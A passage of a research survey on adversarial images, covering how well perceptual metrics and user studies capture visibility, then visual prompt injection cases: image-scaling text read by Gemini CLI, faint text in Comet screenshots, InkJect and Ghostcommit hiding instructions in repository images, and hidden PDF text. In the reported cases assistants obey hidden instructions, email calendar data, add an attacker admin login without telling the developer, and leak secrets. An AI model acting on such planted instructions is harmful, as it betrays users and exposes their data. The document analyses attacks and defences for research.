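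The table shows that attacks with the same LPIPS cap can differ in how visible their changes are. PPGD and LPA are two ways of searching for an adversarial image within a cap. With the cap at 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. The difference may be partly because PPGD's changes do not always reach the cap.

The attack capped by LPIPS distance succeeded more often than the norm-bounded attack, and people noticed its changes slightly less often. PPGD with an LPIPS cap of 0.5 fooled its target classifier 68.6% of the time, and people noticed 9% of the changes. The norm-bounded attack, limited to 4 levels, succeeded 44.3% of the time, and people noticed 11%. The comparison is rough because the attacks were tested against different classifiers.

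LPIPS figures from different papers may not be on the same scale. Laidlaw and colleagues used equal weights and took the square root of the final sum, while Zhang and colleagues' original formula does not take the square root. A cap of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version equals 0.25 in the original formula with equal weights, and the fitted weights change the number again. We therefore can't compare Mia and Amini's score of 0.628 with the caps in the table unless we know which version they used.

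### Reversing a metric's verdict

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and small perturbations can cause errors in neural networks. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how easily they could change which of two distorted patches a metric rates as closer to the original. They took 12,227 examples from Zhang and colleagues' collection in which every human rater had chosen the same patch, and perturbed that patch until the metric rated the other one as closer.

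One attack could change each pixel value by at most about 4 levels. Another could change a single pixel in the patch by any amount.

| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by faint noise | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG, a larger classifier) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
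| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The last two columns count only examples on which the measure originally matched human judgement. LPIPS matched human judgement much more often than L2 did, but its correct results were also much easier to reverse. DISTS, a later metric that compares texture and structure, was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and resisted the faint noise better than L2, so greater accuracy does not always come with this weakness.

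An attacker can fool a metric without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu built 2,726 examples against the AlexNet version of LPIPS by combining slight warping with faint noise, then tested them on other metrics. The examples reversed 43% of the correct results from the VGG version of LPIPS, 26% from SSIM, 12% from L2, and 13% from a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate small shifts.

Ghildyal and Liu judged their perturbations imperceptible from the size of the pixel errors and by looking at the images themselves, without running a new study with viewers. This seems reasonable for changes of 4 levels, since Laidlaw's workers noticed such changes in only about 7% of pairs.

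All these attacks make a metric overestimate a difference. This is useful to someone who wants to post a copyrighted picture without being caught by software that looks for similar images, but not to someone who has to keep LPIPS low while attacking a VLM. That attacker would benefit from the opposite error, where the metric rates a visible change as small.

### Why a constraint is a harder test than a score

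Researchers use perceptual metrics in two ways. They may make an image by some other method and score it afterwards, or they may put the metric inside the optimiser. LPA does the latter by searching for an image that maximises

attack loss − *λ* × max(0, LPIPS distance − cap)

The attack loss rises as the classifier favours a wrong label more strongly. The second term is zero while the image stays within the cap and grows as the image moves further outside it. If the result is still outside the cap, LPA multiplies *λ* by 10 and repeats the search.

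For an image that was not optimised against the metric, the score will be misleading only if the image happens to contain a change that the metric misjudges. Optimisation makes such changes more likely. If the metric underrates some kind of visible change, the optimiser can make that change with little effect on the score, and it will do so whenever the change helps the attack.

Suppose a metric badly underrates one in every thousand visible changes. A researcher who checks 100 finished images has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them and concluding that the metric works well. But an optimiser that can follow the metric's gradients may find these rare changes directly, because it doesn't sample at random. Good agreement with people on ordinary distortions therefore doesn't guarantee that a cap on the metric will keep an attack invisible.

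Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, provide some evidence that the kind of neural network underlying some image distance measures can represent two images almost identically even when people see them as different. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a real photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. For three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, people chose the photograph at most 5.33% of the time.

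LPIPS is harder to fool in this way because it compares several layers, including early ones that preserve more of the picture's detail. Laidlaw's study is also somewhat reassuring, since two of its seven attacks optimised against LPIPS, which still followed the averages closely. But people noticed 45% of LPA's changes at the largest cap, so a researcher who uses LPIPS as a constraint has to choose the cap by testing the results on people.

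A norm bound is a crude guide to appearance, but under a bound of 2, no optimiser can change a pixel value by more than 2 levels. If people cannot see any change that small, no attack within the bound will be visible. An LPIPS cap allows more kinds of change at a given level of visibility, but it does not guarantee that people will miss the most visible change it allows.

Another option is to have people judge similarity during the search. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used an algorithm that generates a small group of altered images, keeps the best and produces a new group from them. A person chose the images that looked closest to the original, so the algorithm needed no formula for distance. Around ten choices were enough to find an image that fooled a classifier. Different people made similar choices, which could differ from those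 based on a norm.

The method worked on small, simple images such as digits and traffic signs, and even fooled networks trained to resist norm-bounded changes. But a person who picks the closest images from a group may still see that all of them have changed, so showing that the chosen images are indistinguishable from the originals would need a separate test.

### Sturdier metrics

Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to make LPIPS harder to fool by refitting its weights to predict people's choices while an attacker perturbed one of the distorted patches. They called the result R-LPIPS.

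Agreement with people improved modestly. On patches distorted by neural networks, a perturbation of up to 8/255 lowered agreement from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS. On noise, blur and similar distortions, R-LPIPS scored 2.1 points higher than LPIPS under attack but 3.6 points lower without an attack.

In another test, they searched for perturbations of up to 0.05 that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly every test image, while R-LPIPS stayed low. They took 0.5 from Laidlaw's study as the threshold at which people notice a difference, and they count the result as a failure of LPIPS because they consider such changes nearly imperceptible. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is almost 13 pixel levels, and Laidlaw's workers noticed many changes of 8 levels, so some of the high LPIPS scores may have been right.

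Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to constrain attacks on a defence that Laidlaw and colleagues had built by training a classifier on LPIPS-bounded attacks. Under LPA with an LPIPS cap of 0.5, the better of two such classifiers labelled 9.8% of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% when the same cap was applied to R-LPIPS instead. But R-LPIPS gives some perturbations much lower scores than LPIPS does, so a cap of 0.5 may permit larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues show a few of the resulting images and describe the changes as invisible, but they did not test this on viewers.

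Later metrics have mostly improved on LPIPS in other respects. DreamSim combines three large vision models and fine-tunes them on human judgements of synthetic images. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), it agrees best with those judgements, but adversarial perturbations can distort its scores too. LipSim approximates DreamSim with a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, which allows provable limits on how far an attacker can move the score. The 2025 paper instead builds metrics from versions of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) trained to be robust to perturbations.

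These metrics focus more on what a picture means, which helps to judge whether two pictures show similar scenes. But two photographs of the same beach can be very similar in meaning even when anyone can see that they differ. An attacker whose image has to pass a side-by-side comparison needs a measure of visible differences.

*CLPIPS* (2026) refits LPIPS to the rankings people give when they try to recreate a picture by rewriting the prompt for an image generator. It concludes that current metrics still do not fully match the judgements of particular users on particular tasks. Applying a threshold from one setting to another, such as from photographs of animals to screenshots, is therefore risky.

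Researchers also still test metrics without collecting human judgements. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS on 10,000 pairs of texture samples for each generation method. It assumed that people would find two samples of a real texture more alike than a real sample and a generated one, and DreamSim fitted this assumption most consistently. The assumption is plausible but becomes less reliable as generators improve, because people may no longer be able to tell which sample is real.

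## What people notice depends on how they are asked

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of image distance measures by showing the altered images to people, but the results depend heavily on the task. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed students pictures recoloured with an Instagram filter. The students flagged 98.6% of the pictures when the original was shown alongside, but only between 33% and 39% when it was not.

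### Who does the looking

Researchers have to decide whether to show viewers the original image and whether to warn them that some images have been tampered with, and each combination of these choices resembles the situation of a different observer.

A user who opens a picture from an email sees one image, without warning, and is probably thinking about something else. A bystander who walks past a poster is in the same position but has less time. A moderator also sees one image at a time but is looking for problems. The study design closest to the moderator's situation warns people and then shows them single images.

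A side-by-side comparison suits fewer cases. It suits an investigator who obtains the manufacturer's stock photograph and compares it with the seller's version. It also suits people who protect their own portraits with the method in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), which perturbs portraits so that anyone who trains an image generator on them gets a poor likeness. These people have the original and presumably care how the published version looks. Xu and colleagues keep the change within 4/255, because much larger limits in earlier work, such as 32/255, tend to produce visible noise.

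Participants in all four user studies described below were told to look for alterations. The detection rates therefore probably overstate how often an unwarned user or bystander would notice that the same images had been altered, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested how visible the changes are when M-Attack-V2 perturbs a photograph so that VLMs describe something else. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. With perturbations limited to 16/255, participants flagged 42% of the perturbed images. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that 58% pass a human check even when people are looking for perturbations.

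The 42% is a hit rate, the share of altered images that participants called altered. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean images they called altered, was only 2%. We need both rates to interpret the result, because equal rates would mean that participants were guessing.

The sensitivity index d-prime (d′) combines the two rates. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression of strangeness, and that these impressions vary from image to image along a bell curve. Altered images have a curve of the same shape, shifted upwards. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression passes a threshold. The index is the size of the shift, in standard deviations:

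d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, *z*(0.42) is about −0.20 and *z*(0.02) is about −2.05, so d′ is about 1.85, compared with 0 for pure guessing.

A d′ of 1.85 is fairly high, which suggests that people missed so many altered images mainly because they were reluctant to call an image altered, and less because the changes were hard to see. The model predicts that with a threshold halfway between the two curves, the same people would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

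The model also predicts that these people would be right about 90% of the time if they were shown one altered and one clean photograph and told to pick the altered one. Two papers could therefore report 42% and 90% for equally visible changes.

The estimate is rough because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a low false-alarm rate. The 2% rate varied between groups of participants with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A shift of one standard deviation either way gives a d′ from about 1.6 to 2.5.

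At a perturbation limit of 8/255, people flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.88. Halving the limit lowered the hit rate by about a third but d′ by about half. The hit rate alone understates how much harder the alterations became to detect, because people also flagged clean images more often.

The false-alarm rate also determines how much work it takes a moderator to find an attack. Half the images in this study were altered, but on a real site the share would be far smaller. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is altered at 16/255 and moderators perform as the participants did. Out of 100,000 uploads, they would catch 42 of the 100 altered images and wrongly flag about 2,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. The attack could escape moderation in practice even though people can see it quite well.

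Zhao and colleagues' second study ranks four attacks by how perturbed their images look, but it doesn't show how often people would detect any of them. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack at 16/255. All 40 were perturbed, but participants were told that exactly half were and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack. Because participants had to select half of the images, these four figures had to average 50% however visible the changes were.

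### The same limit, a different answer

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, also asked people to judge single images but got a very different result at 8/255. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and showed each person 50 pictures of birds that were either clean or perturbed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels.

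People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted more than half of the pictures perturbed by up to 4 levels and over 80% of those perturbed by up to 8 levels (8/255). Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged only 27.4% of pictures at 8/255.

The design of the bird survey probably explains part of the gap. Each set of 50 consisted of ten pictures in five versions, one clean and four perturbed. Although participants judged one picture at a time, they saw the original and its altered copies in the same session and could compare them from memory, which a moderator could rarely do. Redgrave and Czajka also began by showing people a clean picture next to one perturbed at 8/255, so participants knew what kind of noise to look for.

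Four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed, compared with half in the other study. People who notice that most pictures look altered may lower their threshold for calling a picture altered, which raises both hits and false alarms. The attacks also differed. Redgrave and Czajka perturbed their pictures to fool two ordinary bird classifiers, and noise built for one purpose can look quite different from noise built for another, even under the same limit.

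Viewing time may matter too. Workers in Laidlaw's study saw each photograph for only one second, and they rarely noticed changes of 4 levels even with the original for comparison. So a limit such as 8/255 has no single detection rate.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones when a human operator might spot the problem. Their argument is reasonable for systems with an attentive operator.

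### Taking the original away

Liu and colleagues changed the task but kept the attacks the same, so their study gives better evidence of how much seeing the original image helps people notice changes. They ran 20 attacks in 23 settings on six image datasets, including traffic signs, house numbers and ordinary photographs. Half the attacks altered an image to fool a trained classifier, with a default perturbation limit of 8/255 where the attack needed one. The other half were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a classifier so that a certain pattern in an image later triggers an error.

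Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with about 30,000 judgements. One group compared each altered image with its original. A second group judged single images after seeing three clean examples from the same collection, and a third judged single images without examples. The last row of the table gives d′ calculated from the overall rates.

| | Original alongside | Three clean examples | No examples |
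|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Approximate d′ | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues expected people without examples to do worst, but this group caught more altered images than the group with examples. The researchers take this as evidence against the claim that attacks easily escape novices who don't know the data. They also note that the extra hits came with extra false alarms. The group without examples caught more because it was more inclined to call any image altered, and its lower d′ suggests that it was worse at telling altered images from clean ones.

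These d′ values are approximate, because they pool attacks that range from nearly invisible to glaring, and because comparing a pair is not quite the task the formula describes. Still, d′ falls from left to right, as we would expect if the original, and to a lesser extent the examples, gave people useful information.

Not having the original image for comparison reduced detection much more for some attacks than for others. Students with the original flagged 92.7% of images from attacks that add a visible patch, and those with only clean examples flagged 89.0%. For noise added to fool a trained classifier, the figures were 62.0% and 49.4%. Detection fell most for the Instagram filter because its results look like pictures people see every day. The data therefore clearly reflect Gilmer and colleagues' distinction between indistinguishable and non-suspicious inputs.

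WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, was the hardest to spot without the original. People shown no examples flagged 32.6% of its images, only about 9 percentage points more than the overall rate for clean images.

Noise was also harder to notice in detailed photographs than on plain backgrounds. People wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in each of the three tasks, but those who were shown no examples flagged 48.8% of the clean images in a collection of digits on coloured backgrounds. Detection rates averaged over tiny digits and traffic signs may therefore be poor predictors of how often people notice noise in the larger photographs sent to VLMs.

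Liu and colleagues had first tried to recruit workers on Mechanical Turk. The 200 questionnaires they collected included some identical pairs and some completely different pairs as checks. Workers called about half of the identical pairs different and about half of the completely different pairs different, which gives a d′ of roughly zero, so Liu and colleagues abandoned the attempt. Without those checks, the data might have been mistaken for evidence that people miss half of all alterations. Laidlaw's workers also came from Mechanical Turk but rarely called identical pairs different, so that study doesn't seem to have had this problem.

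### How the metrics fared without a reference

Liu and colleagues computed 24 metrics, each comparing an altered image with its original. They ranked the 23 attack settings by each metric and by how often people flagged the images, then correlated the two rankings. A positive number in the table means that people flagged an attack more often when its changes were larger by that metric.

| Metric | Original alongside | Three clean examples | No examples |
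|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| L2 distance | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Largest change to any value (L∞) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

All five correlations weakened when people couldn't see the original image. LPIPS held up best, perhaps because it responds to patterns that people recognise as well as to the size of the change. But it was a poor guide to how noticeable the Instagram filter was. The filter's average LPIPS was 0.083, close to the 0.072 of an attack that adds a square patch. People shown clean examples flagged 99.1% of the patched images, but without the original, people never flagged more than 39% of the filtered ones.

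The metrics tracked people's suspicion more closely when Liu and colleagues considered only attacks that spread noise over the whole image. The correlation for LPIPS was 0.81 when clean examples were included and 0.75 when they were not. These images differ mainly in how much noise they contain, and more noise usually increases both the measured distance and people's suspicion.

For the same attacks, the correlation for L∞, the norm that attack papers usually cap, was 0.05 with examples and 0.04 without. Several of the attacks shared a limit of 8/255, so their L∞ values varied little, but people still flagged some of them more than others. Attacks from two papers that both use 8/255 may therefore differ considerably in how visible their noise is.

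### Six attacks without a norm bound

Some attacks drop the norm bound and try to make changes that look natural. Their developers often call the results imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim for six such attacks with 346 people. Three of the attacks recolour the photograph, and three rework it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The study started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the researchers had checked for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing.

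Participants first had to pass a colour blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 clean photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. Because Fazlija and colleagues drew the two sets of 50 independently, participants usually had no original for comparison.

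Fazlija and colleagues called an attack imperceptible only if they had evidence that its images and the clean ones received nearly the same average rating. They used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test may fail to find a difference just because the study is too small. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One must show that the gap between the averages is above −0.2 points, and the other that it is below +0.2.

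They chose the 0.2 margin by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of clean photographs varied. In the most variable experiment, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin thus reflects normal variation between groups of raters, and we can't infer from it how large a gap would lead someone to reject a picture.

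The choice of margin made no difference here, because all six attacks were far from passing. The last column of the table combines eight automated measures of image quality into one score, and higher is better.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Altered images, average rating | Clean images, average rating | Gap | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 17 |
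| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 11 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 21 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 21 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 31 |

Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a gap more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues tested a seventh attack on another 50 people. It had a gap of 1.01 and fooled the classifier only 3.6% of the time.

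Clean photographs received lower ratings when they appeared among AdvPP's or ACA's images. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Subtle alterations to some photographs apparently made people less sure about the clean ones too. A hit rate or an average rating for the altered images alone would not show this effect.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the six attacks are imperceptible to people looking for edits. They are weaker evidence about what a casual user would notice, because participants had seen examples of common edits and passed a test on them. The attacks also targeted a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, so they may have had to make larger changes than they would need against an ordinary model.

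### Automated scores against ratings

Ranking the attacks by automated score nearly reverses the order people gave them. Natural Color Fool, whose garish recolouring people found easiest to spot, scored highest, while AdvPP and ACA scored lowest.

The number of images may explain part of this reversal. Most of the eight measures compare the whole set of altered images with the whole set of clean ones. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier so often that it supplied about 2,700 images, compared with about 240 for AdvPP. Fréchet distance, one of the eight, tends to be too high for small sets, which would penalise AdvPP for its low success rate.

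Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. For each attack, they correlated each metric with people's average rating of each image. TOPIQ, a recent metric based on a neural network, was the best overall. Its correlation was 0.459 for SemanticAdv and 0.267 for DiffAttack, but at most 0.135 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative correlation for cAdv.

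No metric, including LPIPS, had a correlation above 0.27 for any attack except SemanticAdv. These correlations are much lower than the 0.59 to 0.78 that Liu and colleagues found for LPIPS in *Hide and Seek*, but they compared averages for whole attacks, whereas Fazlija and colleagues compared individual images from the same attack. A metric can distinguish a crude attack from a subtle one and still be nearly useless for choosing between two images made by the same method.

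Noisy ratings explain some of the low correlations. Participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 images from Natural Color Fool, fewer than two per image, so the averages were too unstable for any metric to predict well. But AdvPP's 241 images received about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was still 0.097.

GPT-4o, an older VLM from OpenAI, was more useful than the metrics, though not for the hardest cases. Fazlija and colleagues gave it instructions based on those for participants and had it rate each image separately. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the clean photographs. For four of the attacks, it gave negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images, but the figure was only 61.4% for ACA and 29.5% for AdvPP.

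A researcher could use a model such as GPT-4o to discard obvious failures. Having it rate 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people. But on average, GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images positively and people rated them negatively, so a good score from the model is not evidence that people would accept an image.

### What an LPIPS score can support

A low LPIPS score is some evidence that an altered image is close to its original. The score is most informative for comparing several kinds of noise applied to similar pictures and scored with the same version of LPIPS. *Hide and Seek* suggests that, in such comparisons, the noise with the lower average score will usually be less noticeable, even to people who never see the original.

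The score does not measure what share of people would notice the change. That share also depends on what people see, what they have been told and how willing they are to say that an unaltered picture has been altered, and the formula includes none of these. An average score does not show that a particular image would go unnoticed. A high score is also poor evidence that an image would arouse suspicion, as the Instagram filter shows.

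To claim that an attack would get past a moderator, researchers need to show people images one at a time, include plenty of clean ones, and report both hits and false alarms. To claim that an ordinary user would miss it, they also need to give people another task involving the image, such as asking an assistant about it, and ask only afterwards whether anything looked wrong.

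## Inputs that show a person one thing and a model another

In the user studies above, people judged the same picture that the attack was meant to give the model. Users of deployed products don't always see what the model receives, because software in between may shrink an image, extract the text from a document or open a file that the user never looks at. An attacker who exploits one of these steps can give the model a legible instruction without having to keep changes to the input small.

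This kind of concealment mostly matters in third-party injection. A malicious user who wants the model to read an instruction can simply type it.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many services shrink large images before passing them to a model. The software calculates each pixel of the smaller copy from a few pixels of the original, and it may give some of those far more weight than others. Someone who controls the original can therefore determine much of the smaller copy by changing a minority of the original's pixels, while the full-size picture still looks ordinary.

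Researchers first used image scaling attacks against image classifiers. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes a 2019 demonstration in which a picture of sheep became a picture of a wolf when software shrank it. Lohn warned in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) that the default settings of some common machine learning systems were vulnerable.

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits applied the idea to prompt injection. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* mainly describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the shrunken copy the model received contained instructions. The assistant followed them and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications.

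The attack deceived the person who uploaded the picture, and Gemini CLI offered no preview that could have warned them. It also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark assistant, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the shrunken version that the model received. Trail of Bits had to work out which shrinking method each system used, and gives no success rates.

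AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a brief news summary, reports that Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user has to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits says it used the default settings for the Zapier connection, which let the assistant use Zapier's tools without asking. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns Google's defaults and the other Zapier's. Google's reported objection concerns what the assistant may do without permission and does not address the difference between the two pictures.

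In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a picture works. They used an image generator to make 300 scenes containing instructions and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model did not report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after they shrank the picture.

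| Size after shrinking | Reduction in width | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack works mainly under aggressive compression. Few services would shrink a picture to 64 pixels, but the amount of reduction may matter more than the final size. Fitting a phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide to Gemma 3's 896-pixel input reduces its width by a factor of 4.5, which is between the reductions in the top two rows. The low success rate at 336 pixels therefore doesn't show that large uploads are safe.

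The study also doesn't show that people would miss the text, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model, rather than people, checked the full-size pictures. Text that appears when software shrinks a picture may also appear when a person sees the picture as a thumbnail or from across a room, so hiding the text from people depends on the size at which they view the picture.

### Faint text and nearly blank pictures

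A picture can also hide text from people even when it reaches the model unaltered. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. The attacker's page contained instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background. The user saw nothing unusual, but the assistant read the text and treated it as commands.

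Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. According to their timeline, they reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. The timeline lists no reply. They suspect that Comet extracts text from the screenshot and passes that text to the model, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. They don't report testing whether other people could read the text.

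*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes InkJect, a similar attack that the AI security company DeepKeep announced in July 2026. The attacker puts an image in a public code repository, with instructions in nearly invisible lettering such as white on white. In one test, a developer pointed a model to the repository and asked it to add a simple information page to a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without telling the developer.

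DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 susceptible to the attack and informed OpenAI and Anthropic. Davison doesn't report a reply from either company. The account also gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

DeepKeep also had to get past software that scans images for text. Skewing the lettering or distorting its perspective was enough to defeat these scanners. The models could still read the text, and presumably a person could too. An attacker who has to evade both people and scanners may therefore need to combine distortion with the white-on-white colouring, which hides the instruction from people.

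### Pictures nobody opens and text that doesn't print

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack called Ghostcommit. The picture it used did not have to look like anything in particular because "nobody looks at images," according to the researchers, whom NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes.

The attacker submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. It adds an image containing instructions and an innocent-looking file of project conventions that refers to the image. Reviewers see the image listed as a binary file and typically don't open it. When a developer later asks a coding assistant for routine work, the assistant reads the conventions, opens the image and follows its instructions to copy the project's passwords and access keys into the code in disguised form. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker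 can recover the passwords and keys.

Hiding a malicious prompt in an image deceives the human reviewers first and the developer later. It also gets past automated reviewers, which skip images by default. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that the review tools Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit flagged the same request as high severity when the researchers wrote it in plain text.

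Some projects might not have caught the plain version either. The researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 active public repositories and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. That figure may overstate an outsider's chances of avoiding review, because it could include many changes by trusted maintainers to their own projects.

The coding tool affected whether the assistant obeyed more than the model did. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when run in Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same instructions and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried there. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS reports a reply from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

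PDF files can also show a person one thing and a model another. A PDF stores characters along with instructions for drawing them, and it can contain characters that never appear on the screen or on paper. An assistant that extracts the stored text will receive these characters, while one that works from images of the pages will not. An employer might be deceived this way if they read a job application on paper and also ask an assistant to summarise the file.

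One remedy is to tell the user what the software found. Google (2025) says that when Gemini summarises a file and a defence stops malicious instructions in it, the user sees a security notification with a link to an explanation. The notification only helps when the defence detects the instructions.

### Which two things to compare

A norm bound or an LPIPS score compares the attacker's file with a clean original. For these attacks, it is more useful to compare what the person is shown with what the model receives.

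| Case | Shown to the person | Received by the model | Change from a clean original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that shrinks | The full-size version | The small copy | Much larger in the small copy |
| Faint text | The same pixels | The same pixels, or words extracted from them | Can be very small |
| Unopened image | A file name | The whole picture | There may be no original |
| PDF with undrawn text | The drawn page | The stored characters | Zero on the page |

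A PDF with undrawn text is the clearest case. Its pages look exactly the same as those of a copy without that text, so the L2 and LPIPS distances between them are 0 and SSIM is 1. These scores are the same whether the assistant extracts the hidden text and follows it or receives only the page images.

The same distortion measure can give different values before and after an image is shrunk. Suppose a program shrinks an image by keeping one pixel in 16, and an attacker changes only those pixels, each by 100 levels. The root-mean-square error is 25 at full size and 100 in the small copy, so the PSNR falls from about 20 dB to about 8 dB. A per-pixel bound of 8/255 would exclude this attack even if no user could see the hidden text. The same bound would allow off-white lettering that differs from a white background by 5 levels, which some models may be able to read.

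To test whether an image shows a person one thing and a model another, researchers can check if the model can recover an instruction that a person using the product's normal display would miss. They would need to show people that display and give the model its actual input, using the same files for both. This is a better test than comparing the pixels each receives. Shrinking changes the pixels of harmless images too, and a model may read faint text that a person misses even when both receive identical pixels.

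Zhao and colleagues built a partial version of this test into a defence called ScaleGuard. It reads the text in the full-size picture and in nine shrunken copies, and rejects the picture if words missing from the full-size version appear consistently in the copies. On 70 attack pictures, it lowered the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker adapted to it once, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new pictures. Ordinary processing such as blurring or JPEG compression had almost no effect in a similar experiment.

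ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean pictures in the first test, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. It also uses a model in place of a person, so if the model can read faint lettering at full size, ScaleGuard will find the same words in every version and let the picture through, even though a user might not see them.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or always showing the user a preview of what the model will receive. A preview would expose text that appears only in the shrunken copy. It would help little against faint text, because the user would see the same faint text in the preview. To expose faint text, the product would have to show the extracted words in ordinary type. Trail of Bits considers it more important to prevent text in an image from triggering a sensitive action without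 the user's explicit confirmation.

### When nobody views the input

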